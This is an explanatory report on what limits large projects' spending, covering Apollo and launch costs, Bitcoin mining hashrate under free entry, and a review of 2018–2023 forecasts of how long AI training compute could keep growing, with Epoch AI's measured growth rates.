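It may be wrong to call this a loss of public support, since there had never been much. The historian Roger Launius found that through the 1960s most Americans did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except in a poll taken around the first landing. Apollo had the support of politicians, who agreed that the United States had to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and winning the race removed the reason for that support.

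Apollo's peak is therefore weak evidence about the largest share of output the United States could devote to a project. It shows how much the government spent on a goal it badly wanted and could define precisely. Spending on a project with no natural end might peak at a lower share or a much higher one.

### Launch costs after Apollo

Apollo left launch sites, engineers and two unused Saturn V rockets, but NASA had ended Saturn V production, and the cost of reaching orbit did not keep falling. Railroads, by contrast, left track that later customers could use at lower cost.

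Launch costs depend heavily on how many rockets fly. Dreier puts spending on the Saturn V at $6.6 billion, or $80 billion in 2025 dollars. Thirteen flew, each able to carry about 140 tonnes to low Earth orbit, so the cost including development was around $44,000 a kilogram in 2025 dollars. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, a web page that reproduces planning figures from the time, gives $63 million for one more Saturn V if NASA had launched ten a year. That is $450 a kilogram, or between $3,000 and $5,500 in 2025 dollars, depending on the price index. The estimate leaves out development and assumes far more launches than the four NASA made in 1969, its busiest year.

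The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, was supposed to make launches cheap by reusing the spacecraft. Its planners in the early 1970s expected dozens of flights a year at about $10 million each. It never flew more than nine times in a year, and technicians had to inspect and repair it extensively between flights. The whole programme cost about $209 billion for 135 flights. With a full load of about 27 tonnes per flight, that is roughly $80,000 a kilogram in 2025 dollars, almost twice the figure for the Saturn V.

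The large improvement came after 2010 from a private company, SpaceX, which first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015 and now reuses most of them. A launch has a list price of about $70 million and carries about 17.5 tonnes when the booster is recovered, so customers pay about $4,000 a kilogram. SpaceX's own costs are probably lower. The $4,000 price is within the range that planners calculated for a mass-produced Saturn V, which suggests that frequent launches matter as much as reuse.

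Launch activity recovered when launches became cheaper, but the recovery took decades and the buyers were different. The world made about 140 orbital launches in 1967 and only about 55 in 2005. It passed the old record in 2021 and reached about 260 in 2024, more than half of them by SpaceX. Most of SpaceX's launches carried its own Starlink satellites, which it uses to sell internet access.

Cheaper launches have not brought back spending on the scale of Apollo. NASA's budget has averaged 0.7% of federal spending since the programme ended, according to The Space Report's *Space Data Insights*. In 2025 NASA's budget was 0.08% of GDP, about the same share as in 1960. Nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972.

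## Bitcoin mining power since 2009

NASA's spending stopped growing when Congress stopped raising its budget. Nobody sets a budget for Bitcoin mining, but miners compete for a reward of known size, which limits what they can afford to spend.

Bitcoin is a digital currency that has run since January 2009 without a central bank or a company in charge. Miners are the people and firms whose machines keep its records. The combined computing power of their machines, called the hashrate, has doubled about 47 times in less than 18 years. Better machines and higher spending both drove this growth, and Bitcoin's public records make it possible to estimate how much each contributed.

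### How mining works

Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of blocks, each listing recent payments. To add a block, a miner combines its contents with an arbitrary number and puts the result through a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random. The block is valid only if the output falls below a threshold. Guessing is the only way to find a number that works, and each guess is one hash. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), a valid block took about 480 sextillion guesses on average when the network was making 800 exahashes a second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ hashes).

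The first miner to find a valid block receives newly created bitcoins, plus fees from the people whose payments the block contains. The number of new coins started at 50 a block and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. Since April 2024 it has been 3.125.

The software adjusts the threshold every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, so that miners find a block every ten minutes on average. If miners double the number of machines, blocks arrive twice as fast until the next adjustment, which doubles the number of guesses each block takes. A miner who adds machines wins a larger share of the coins, but all miners together still find about 144 blocks a day.

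### The free-entry condition

Anyone can buy a mining machine and download the software. When mining is profitable, people add machines, the difficulty rises and each machine earns less. When mining loses money, some miners switch off and the others earn more. If electricity were the only cost, the hashrate would settle where

hashrate × energy per hash × price of energy = revenue per second

or

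hashrate = revenue per second / (energy per hash × price of energy)

Miners' total revenue per second is the number of coins per block, including fees, times the price of a bitcoin, divided by 600 seconds. Under what economists call the free-entry condition, miners join until their total cost per second equals this revenue.

At the end of 2024 a bitcoin cost $93,390, so the new coins were worth about $486 a second. The Cambridge researchers surveyed miners with nearly half of the world's hashrate and estimated that machines used 28.2 joules per terahash (10¹² hashes) in June 2024. The median miner paid $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity. With these figures, the formula gives a break-even hashrate of 1,380 exahashes a second. The actual hashrate was 796, so electricity took about 58% of revenue. Including other running expenses raises the median cost to $55.50 per megawatt-hour and the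 share of revenue to 71%, with the rest going to machines and profit.

The free-entry condition adds a claim about spending to the identity that splits a quantity into spending and price-performance. It implies that spending follows revenue. With steady energy prices and growth measured in logarithms,

growth of hashrate = growth of revenue + growth of hashes per joule

Better machines therefore don't reduce what miners spend as a group. If every machine needed half as much electricity, the hashrate would double and the total bill would stay the same. *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* (Ma, Gans and Tourky, 2018) showed that free entry alone determines how many resources miners use for a given reward. Bitcoin's electricity use rose 17% in the year to June 2024, even though the energy needed per hash fell 24%.

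Miners' costs differ, so only the last miner to enter breaks even, as in the model in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025), and miners with cheaper power make a profit. If all miners had the same costs, free entry would make their total spending equal the total reward, according to *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021), which compares mining to economist Gordon Tullock's model of people spending money to compete for a fixed prize.

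Some researchers have used the formula in reverse to calculate what a bitcoin should be worth from the cost of mining it. *Elementary Bitcoin economics* (2022) objects that this assumes the market is already in equilibrium. Without that assumption, the formula gives only the hashrate that miners would supply at a given price.

### The cost of the machines

A miner who already owns a machine only has to consider running costs when deciding whether to turn it on, but someone deciding whether to enter must also consider the purchase price. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) includes this distinction in its free-entry condition. Because of this difference, revenue can be too low to justify buying machines but high enough to keep existing ones running.

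In Prat and Walter's *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (2018), miners buy machines only when revenue per unit of hashrate reaches a threshold, and their purchases then push revenue per unit back down. The threshold falls at the rate of technical progress, because each new unit of hashrate costs less to buy and run as machines improve. Over long periods, the hashrate therefore grows at about the growth rate of revenue plus the rate of technical progress, much as it does when electricity is the only cost.

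Prat and Walter fitted only two numbers in each of two periods, and their model followed the actual hashrate closely over several years. It was less accurate around the July 2016 halving, which the miners in the model did not anticipate. It also could not reproduce falls in the hashrate, because miners in the model never switch off a machine. In the published version, Prat and Walter (2021) concluded that miners spend a significant share of their rewards on equipment.

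Machines were an especially large expense when hardware was improving quickly. Taylor (2017) calculated that a machine earned 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, because mining difficulty had risen by an average of 13.7% every two weeks. The Antminer S9, a leading machine, cost $2,100 in July 2017. Each day it earned about $10 and used about $1.60 of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

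### Efficiency and revenue by era

Miners started with the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They moved to graphics chips in late 2010, and a few then used reprogrammable chips. From 2013 they switched to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed only for mining.

The table splits the growth in hashrate into these eras. Revenue is the value of each day's new coins, excluding fees. The hashrates before 2017 come from the recorded difficulty. The first two energy figures are from *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (Lasi and Saul, 2020), which rounds to powers of ten. The next two are from Taylor, and the last is from the Cambridge survey.

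| Period | Main hardware | Growth in hashrate | Joules per terahash | Revenue per day | Share of growth from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 to April 2011 | General processors, then graphics chips | 330× | 10 million to 1 million | $580 to $7,200 | 40% |
| April 2011 to January 2013 | Graphics chips | 40× | 1 million to 300,000 | $7,200 to $70,000 | 33% |
| January 2013 to July 2017 | ASICs replace graphics chips | 300,000× | 300,000 to 98 | $70,000 to $4.5 million | 64% |
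| July 2017 to December 2024 | ASICs | 130× | 98 to 28 | $4.5 million to $42 million | 25% |

Over the whole period, efficiency supplied 47% of the growth and higher spending on electricity supplied 53%. Measured in logarithms, about four fifths of the increase in spending came from higher revenue, which grew about 73,000-fold. The price of a bitcoin rose more than a million-fold, from 8 cents to $93,390, while the number of new coins per day fell by a factor of 16. The rest of the increase in spending came from electricity's share of revenue, which was about 20 times as large in 2024 as in 2010.

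The table begins in July 2010 because no earlier price record exists. The hashrate had already grown about 200-fold since January 2009, without any dollar revenue to explain it. The early miners were a few enthusiasts. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* estimates that fewer than 85 ordinary processors were mining just before July 2010.

The efficiency shares are approximate, especially in the early eras. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) puts the gain from general processors to graphics chips at about sixfold instead of tenfold, which would reduce the first share to 31%. Prat and Walter measured progress by the cost of buying and running a machine, not by energy alone. They found that between April 2011 and January 2013 revenue grew 4.1× a year and the technology improved 3.3× a year, so efficiency's share was 46%. From October 2014 to March 2017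 revenue grew 1.2× a year and the technology improved 2.1× a year, so the share was 80%.

The largest efficiency gain came from a one-time switch to ASICs, chips designed specifically for mining. Prat and Walter estimated that the total cost of buying and running one terahash per second of capacity fell from $5.6 million in April 2011 to $1,825 in October 2014. Later gains have been much smaller. ASICs were first made with old manufacturing processes, but within about three years they were made with the most advanced ones. After that, they could improve only as fast as chipmaking did. Neumueller found that progress had slowed noticeably since 2020.

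In the last row, revenue accounts for 46% of the growth. Another 29% arose because miners spent a larger share of their revenue on electricity, about a sixth in 2017 and three fifths in 2024. The share was low in 2017 because bitcoin's price had just risen sharply and machines were scarce, so existing miners made large profits. Slower progress has since raised it by keeping machines useful for longer, which spreads their purchase price over more hashes. The row slightly understates the contribution of efficiency, because it compares one of the best machines of 2017 with the average machine of 2024. If the average machine in 2017 used 50% more energy per hash than the S9, efficiency would account for about a third of the growth instead of a quarter.

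### What happened when revenue fell

In 2018 the price of a bitcoin fell from nearly $20,000 to just over $3,000. The hashrate kept rising until the autumn, partly because the price was still high enough to make mining profitable and partly because machines ordered during the boom were still arriving. In early November, at about $6,400 a coin, an S9 earned about $2.90 a day and used $1.60 of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. By mid-December the price had halved, and at the autumn hashrate the same machine would have earned less than $1.50 a day. Miners switched off so many machines that the difficulty fell by 31%, which brought an S9's earnings back to about $2.10 a day.

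Lasi and Saul explained the hashrate with revenue, energy costs and a delay before miners responded. To fit the data, they needed a delay of about four years up to 2019 and nine months after that, and their model still missed the late-2018 peak. They attributed the long delay to a shortage of machines. But they left out the cost of the machines, so some of what they counted as profit was probably paying for hardware. They warned that the hashrate might peak around the May 2020 halving if the price stayed near $7,300. The price rose above $60,000 within a year, and the hashrate kept growing.

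China's ban on mining in 2021 cut the hashrate even though mining was profitable. China had hosted nearly half of the world's hashrate that spring, and the difficulty fell 45% between mid-May and mid-July. The remaining miners earned more per hash than before the ban, despite a fall of more than a third in the price of bitcoin. They could not expand immediately because there were too few sites with power, and Neumueller reports that even new machines sat in warehouses. Free entry eventually restored the hashrate, and the difficulty passed its old record in January 2022, about eight months after it began to fall.

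The price fell again in 2022, but this time the hashrate rose. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the hashrate increased from 201 to 332 exahashes a second, while the value of each day's new coins fell by about 40%. Neumueller scaled up American import records to estimate that newly delivered machines had added 147 exahashes a second worldwide, close to the actual increase of 131. The new machines were efficient enough to run at prices that made older ones unprofitable.

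*Elementary Bitcoin economics* also found that mining profits fell to around zero in late 2022, but attributed this to an influx of miners from Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. That is doubtful, because Ethereum miners mostly used graphics chips, which are far too inefficient to mine bitcoin.

The 2024 halving was a cleaner test because everyone knew when it would happen. The value of a day's new coins fell overnight from about $58 million to $29 million, but by early July the difficulty was only about 10% below its peak. The average machine still earned about 1.6 times its electricity cost, so only the least efficient machines had to stop. By the end of the year the hashrate was about 30% higher than before the halving, although daily revenue was still 27% lower.

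In 2018, 2022 and 2024, the hashrate fell by much less than miners' revenue or did not fall at all. Miners had already paid for their machines, so a fall in revenue first reduced their profits and only later their computing power.

### Miners move to AI

Bitcoin's mining difficulty reached a record of almost 156 trillion on 29 October 2025, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality*. In November 2026 it was about 148 trillion, which corresponds to a hashrate of about 1,060 exahashes a second. The period since the October 2025 record is the longest in Bitcoin's history without a new one.

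Low revenue explains part of the decline. At the end of March 2026, publicly traded miners were losing an average of $19,000 on each bitcoin they produced, with operating costs of about $80,000 a coin, according to iProUP's *La minería de Bitcoin pierde rentabilidad y las empresas buscan nuevos ingresos*. They sold 32,000 bitcoins in the first quarter, more than in all of 2025. By August the hashrate had fallen to between 850 and 920 exahashes a second.

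Companies that build AI systems also want the miners' sites, which have cheap electricity and grid connections. In the free-entry condition, the price of energy therefore has to include what the site could earn from another use. U.Today's *Bitcoin Hashrate Drops as Miners Switch to AI* gives revenue per megawatt, apparently per hour, of $57 to $129 for mining and $200 to $500 for AI. These figures are rough and leave out the cost of converting a site, which is much higher for AI, but they show why owners are interested.

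Several large miners have already switched to AI. Core Scientific plans to leave mining by the end of 2026, and its revenue from hosting other companies' computers rose from $15 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $215 million a year later. iProUP puts miners' AI contracts at more than $70 billion. It also reports a forecast by the investment firm CoinShares that AI could supply up to 70% of listed miners' revenue by the end of 2026.

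Their departure has reduced the hashrate less than it might have. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) reported in October that the network was back above 1,000 exahashes a second, even though listed miners had cut their hashrate by 23%. Smaller miners may be buying the used machines and running them where electricity is cheaper, although nobody knows how many machines have returned to the network this way. If so, AI companies are taking over the sites best suited to them, and mining is moving to places with fewer other uses.

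### Revenue as the limit

Mining revenue limited the growth of Bitcoin's hashrate long before world output could have. The hashrate grew about 25× a year until July 2017, 1.9× a year from then until the end of 2024, and about 1.2× a year since. Mining never took more than a tiny share of world output. At the end of 2024, new coins were worth about $15 billion a year, or 0.014% of world output, and that revenue could have doubled six times before reaching 1%.

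Future growth in the hashrate depends on the price of bitcoin and on better machines. If the price is constant, the hashrate grows only as fast as the technology improves, according to *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* (2020). That model leaves out halvings, which cut the number of new coins by an average of 16% a year. If energy per hash kept falling 24% a year, as it did up to June 2024, the hashrate could still grow about 11% a year at a constant price. But if hashes per joule improved by less than 19% a year, the hashrate would eventually shrink unless the price or fees rose. Machines could keep improving at that pace for some time, because the newest one listed in MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware* uses about 9 joules per terahash, a third of the 2024 average.

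When a bitcoin miner doubles its hashrate, it takes coins from other miners. The extra hashing makes the ledger harder to attack, but the network produces no more bitcoins. AI companies also need revenue to pay for their computers, but more compute may produce better models or serve more customers, so spending on it can increase total revenue and perhaps the output of the whole economy. We therefore cannot use the free-entry condition to predict how large AI spending will become, because the revenue that would limit the spending may depend on it.

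## Early forecasts of how long AI compute could grow, 2018 to 2023

Revenue limits what Bitcoin miners can spend, but the laboratories that trained the largest AI models in 2018 had no comparable revenue. Forecasters therefore estimated how long training compute could keep growing by assuming a spending limit, usually based on the cost of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, or on US GDP.

### OpenAI's measurement

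OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (May 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5× a year, and had grown more than 300,000-fold in total. The original version, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law. OpenAI later changed these to 3.4 months and two years.

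OpenAI's unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. That is about 10²⁰ operations. When a paper described its model in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations directly:

operations = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

The calculation multiplies by 2 because each multiply-add is two operations. It multiplies by 3 because training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computing as running the model forwards. One image-recognition network needed 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image and made 128 passes through 1.2 million images during training, which comes to about 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

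When a paper gave too little detail, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. This method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and counting the model's operations directly gives 0.0054.

OpenAI aimed to estimate compute to within a factor of two or three. Even a threefold error at one end of the trend would change its 18 doublings by fewer than two, so measurement error matters little. The choice of systems matters much more, because OpenAI fitted the line to only about 15 well-known results.

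OpenAI attributed some of the growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit the number of chips and physics to limit how much each chip could improve. It thought absolute limits were "far away" because the largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. At the growth rate OpenAI had just measured, those limits were five to seven years away.

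### Why the rate came down

OpenAI's trend line ended with AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, game-playing systems from Google's laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used 3,640 in 2020, less than twice as much, although the trend implied a roughly 500-fold increase over those 31 months. A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, made the same comparison for all the large experiments its author could find. Compute in the largest runs had doubled less than once in three years, while the trend implied about ten doublings.

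A later fit to many more systems from 2012 to 2022 gave a doubling time of 5.7 months, or 4.3× a year. Growth in OpenAI's sample was steep partly because it started from so little compute. From 2012 to 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight graphics processors, and by 2016 some used a hundred. A project that starts with two gaming cards can grow several hundredfold before its cost matters to a large company. The growth was also steep because the sample ended with a system far ahead of its time. Bitcoin's hashrate also grew fastest in its early years.

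### Carey's calculation

Carey (2018) replied to OpenAI within two months in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. He separated the growth of compute into spending and price-performance, then asked when spending would reach the most that anyone might pay.

With a 3.5-month doubling, compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. Carey found that the price of computing had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run but only every 12 years recently, and he used both figures. If *N* is that number of years, the cost of the largest run should grow tenfold every

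1 / (1/0.97 − 1/N) years

which is 1.05 years for *N* = 12 and 1.28 for *N* = 4. Carey got 1.13 and 1.39 because he treated 0.97, the years per tenfold increase, as the number of tenfold increases per year. The slip lengthened his results by about 7% in the first case and 9% in the second.

Carey used a starting cost of $10 million, his estimate for AlphaGo Zero. This included about $3 million for the final run, plus the experiments that preceded it. DeepMind's head had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too.

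He assumed that a government could spend at most 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and that a company could spend at most $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Starting from $10 million, spending could grow tenfold 3.3 times before reaching the company limit and 4.3 times before reaching the government limit. The table shows his results in years from July 2018.

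| | Computing gets 10× cheaper every 12 years | Computing gets 10× cheaper every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Company, $20 billion | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Government, $200 billion | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Government, with new hardware that makes computing another 1,000× cheaper | 8.2 | 10.2 |

This is the source of Carey's range of 3.5 to 10 years. In the corrected calculation, spending accounts for 92% of the growth in compute if prices fall slowly and 76% if they fall quickly, so the trend was spending-driven either way. Carey also noted that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a congressional committee he expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware. By Carey's figures, companies could not have sustained it for that long.

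Carey called his figures upper bounds and said that the trend might stop sooner. It ended years before budgets would have stopped it. He had estimated that companies could sustain the trend until early 2023 at the latest. The largest known training run by then, for OpenAI's GPT-4, cost about $50 million by an early estimate, or 1/400 of his upper bound on spending.

### What the trend meant for progress

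Carey also compared the trend with the computing needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, as a rough guide to what an AI might need to learn as much as an adult knows. The median estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, but estimates ranged from 200 to 7 × 10¹³. On OpenAI's trend, the largest run would have passed the median around the start of 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. The largest runs therefore came close to the median more than three years behind the trend.

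OpenAI had presented its figures as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2019), thought the opposite reading was the natural one. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. Unless something else changed, he expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level. He pointed out that people treat rapidly rising research costs in drug development and chipmaking as bad news.

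Garfinkel saw one way to defend the optimistic reading. Someone could show that a particular amount of computing, such as that of a human brain, was nearly sufficient for general intelligence, and that the trend would reach that amount before costs ended the growth. He doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing.

Garfinkel was right that compute growth of that kind could not last, but progress did not slow when the growth did. GPT-3 was a large advance in language models and used less than twice AlphaGo Zero's compute. The revised growth rate also weakens his conclusion by his own reasoning, because if compute grew 4.3× a year instead of 11.5×, each increase produced more progress than OpenAI's data suggested, and the growth could last longer.

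### Cotra's and Davidson's ceilings

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a report estimating when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She had to project spending over several decades, so her model included a ceiling on it.

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that spending on the largest run would then double about every two years until around 2040. She based that rate on estimates of how much companies would spend on a whole project if they thought a transformative model was within reach, and what share of that would go to the final run. After about 2040, growth would slow until spending reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country, and spending would then rise with GDP at 3% a year. If spending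 instead kept doubling every two years, it would reach 1% of GDP in about 2042, after roughly eight doublings.

Cotra based the limit of 1% of GDP on past national projects such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. She saw merit in basing a firm's limit on the value a transformative model would create and the share the firm could keep, but chose GDP because it offered more points of comparison. One reader objected that multinational companies depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. Using world output would add two or three doublings, or four to six years at Cotra's pace. Another reader thought 1% was too high for a company, because one firm would need an enormous share of the country's wealth.

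Tom Davidson built on Cotra's model in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). In Cotra's version, algorithms and chips improve at steady rates regardless of spending. Davidson made both depend on research, and let AI systems take over part of that research before they could do everything a person can. He set spending as a share of world output, with an upper limit, and let it rise faster once AI's economic value was clear. Spending can therefore raise price-performance, as under Wright's law, and AI can raise the spending limit by raising world output. The changes moved the model's median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

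Cotra's forecast for 2025 was fairly accurate, partly because she overestimated spending and underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy, and the two errors offset each other. She expected a $1 billion training run to use 4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 4 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost around $500 million, so a dollar bought more than twice as much computing as she had assumed.

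Astral Codex Ten also judged Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts close on spending and the price of computing. Cotra and Davidson left out the growing length of training runs, which helped actual compute grow 3.6× a year from 2020 to 2025. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which made each operation about 3× more useful every year instead of the 1.3× they expected. That error explains much of why their dates for human-level AI now look late, but it doesn't affect how long compute can grow.

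Forecasters who expected spending to grow slowly did much worse. In the summer of 2022, participants in a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks gave a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024. GPT-4's training run had probably cost more than that by the end of 2022. The participants also expected spending to take more than eight years to double from 2025 onwards.

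The following year, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used Cotra's ceiling to forecast when a single training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. It found that the cost of training runs had grown about 3.1× a year between 2009 and 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.3× to 3.6×. At 3.1× a year, the cost would grow from GPT-4's $50 million to $233 billion by about 2030.

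### Lohn and Musser's projection

In a January 2022 brief that shares its title with OpenAI's post, Lohn and Musser kept OpenAI's growth rate and asked when the largest training run would cost as much as US GDP. They calculated that one petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on Google's cloud if the chips ran at full speed. OpenAI's trend line, extended to the end of 2021, reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, which would cost more than $450 million at that price.

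From there the cost doubles every 3.4 months. US GDP in their projection grows 3% a year from its 2019 level, to about $23 trillion at the end of 2021. The lifetime formula from the beginning of the report, with a ceiling of 100% of GDP, gives

years left = ln($23 trillion / $450 million) / (ln(11.5) − ln(1.03)) = 10.8 / 2.4 = 4.5

which is June 2026, the date they published. They also allowed for cheaper computing. If a dollar bought twice as much every four years, the date moved to November 2026, and if it did so every two years, to May 2027.

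The line would have reached the cost of other large projects well before that, including the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), in October 2022 and the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023. It would have reached the cost of Apollo in October 2024, but that date assumes Apollo took 2.2% of GDP, which is probably its share of federal spending instead. Using NASA's actual peak of 0.8% of GDP would make the date about five months earlier. Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years. They thought it might already have broken, because GPT-3 had used only about a fifth of the compute that the line implied for its release date.

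Lohn and Musser also estimated the supply of chips. About 123 million graphics processors shipped in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia made 15% of them, a rate of roughly 75 million a year. Data centres supplied 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that data centres also took 37% of its chips, or 28 million a year. Including other makers brought the total to 35 million a year. If each chip lasts three years and performs 163 trillion operations a second, then by December 2025 a single model on the trend would have needed every data-centre chip in the world for three years.

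They knew 35 million was too high, because data-centre chips cost far more than gaming cards. Nvidia shipped fewer than four million data-centre processors in 2023, according to TechInsights. But at OpenAI's growth rate, overestimating the supply tenfold makes the forecast limit only about a year too late.

Lohn and Musser also expected that it would be difficult to make thousands of chips work together. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so developers had to split each copy across many and pass results between them. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model, used 4,480 processors and spread each copy over 280. Lohn and Musser reported that some experts doubted whether developers could go much further with models like GPT-3. xAI's Colossus, the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about 200,000 chips, and the largest training runs now use systems of that size.

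### Which input was wrong

The table compares what the forecasts implied for the largest training run of 2025 with the estimate for Grok 4. The row for OpenAI's trend uses Lohn and Musser's prices. The row for Epoch AI starts from GPT-4's cost in 2022 and applies the growth rate Epoch AI measured.

| Forecast | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend (2018) | 5 × 10²⁹ | $2.6 trillion |
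| Cotra (2020) | 4 × 10²⁶ | $1 billion |
| Forecasting tournament (2022), for 2024 | not asked | $35 million |
| Epoch AI (2023) | not forecast | $1.5 billion |
| Estimate for Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $0.5 billion |

OpenAI's trend was too high by a factor of a thousand in compute and by more in cost. If the largest runs have since kept growing at the rates measured earlier, about 5× a year in compute and 2.4× in amortised cost, the largest in mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations and cost a little over $1 billion. Lohn and Musser's projection for that date was about $27 trillion.

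Changing one input of their calculation at a time shows how much each contributed. The lower starting cost is their own estimate for a trillion-parameter model, which would have been among the largest at the end of 2021.

| Input changed | Years from the end of 2021 until the ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Starting cost of $19 million instead of $450 million | 5.8 |
| Ceiling of 0.8% of GDP instead of 100% | 2.5 |
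| Cost grows 2.4× a year instead of 11.5× | 12.8 |

Lohn and Musser's main error was the growth rate. Their starting cost was also more than twenty times too high, because they read it off OpenAI's trend line instead of taking it from a real model, but correcting it extends their forecast by only a little over a year. Both errors came from that line, which was too steep and therefore ended too high.

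Carey's calculation had the same error. With cost growing 2.4× a year, his $10 million would have taken almost nine years to reach the company ceiling instead of about four. His starting cost was probably also too high. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was a realistic price for GPT-3, which used twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A cost of $4.6 million in 2020, growing 2.4× a year, reaches $370 million in mid-2025, not far below the estimate for Grok 4.

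The spending ceilings in these forecasts remain almost untested because no training run has come close to them. Carey put the Manhattan Project at 1% of GDP, more than double the 0.4% given by other sources, but the lower figure would have shortened his government estimate by only about half a year. His $20 billion limit for companies looks too low, since the largest ones now spend several times that on data centres every year. By March 2025, the hardware in one supercomputer, Colossus, was worth about $7 billion, about a third of his limit.

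None of these calculations included electricity. Lohn and Musser mentioned energy only in a note on emissions, where they described AI's consumption as tiny beside Bitcoin's. The supercomputer Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, the sum Carey set as the limit for a government. Its researchers thought the industry could probably find the money and the chips, but were less confident about the power.

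## What has driven the growth of AI training compute since 2018

The forecasts of 2018 to 2022 failed mainly because they assumed too high a growth rate. Researchers can now measure the actual rate across several hundred models and use records of chips, prices and training times to work out what drove it. Nearly all the measurements come from Epoch AI or its collaborators, so they share much of the same data and any errors in it.

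### How fast training compute has grown

Most of Epoch AI's growth rates for training compute lie between 4× and 5× a year. In the table below, the row for all notable models comes from Epoch AI's regression on 428 models. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, set a record on a well-known test, mattered historically or has many users. The rate for the five largest language models comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, and its interval comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Epoch AI calculated the other rows in 2024.

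| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3× to 5.2× |
| Ten largest of any kind at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Ten largest of any kind at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |
| Five largest language models at release | since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× |

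Epoch's headline for all notable models is 4.4× a year, slightly below the 4.7× in its own regression results.

The rates differ mainly because they cover different models and years. Language models started with far less training compute than image-recognition and game-playing systems, and the compute used to train notable ones grew 9.5× a year from June 2017 to May 2024. The largest language models caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind around mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. After that, their training compute grew about 5× a year.

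Growth in training compute for the ten largest models of any kind slowed around 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that this happened because training runs above about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters of chips.

The rate since 2018 also depends on two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch excluded as outliers. Including them lowers the rate from 4.2× to 3.3×. Epoch's database now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 250 times less than OpenAI's 2018 estimate. The lower figure may leave out the games the system played against itself to produce training data, which used most of its compute. OpenAI's steep trend line therefore depended heavily on how it counted AlphaGo Zero's compute.

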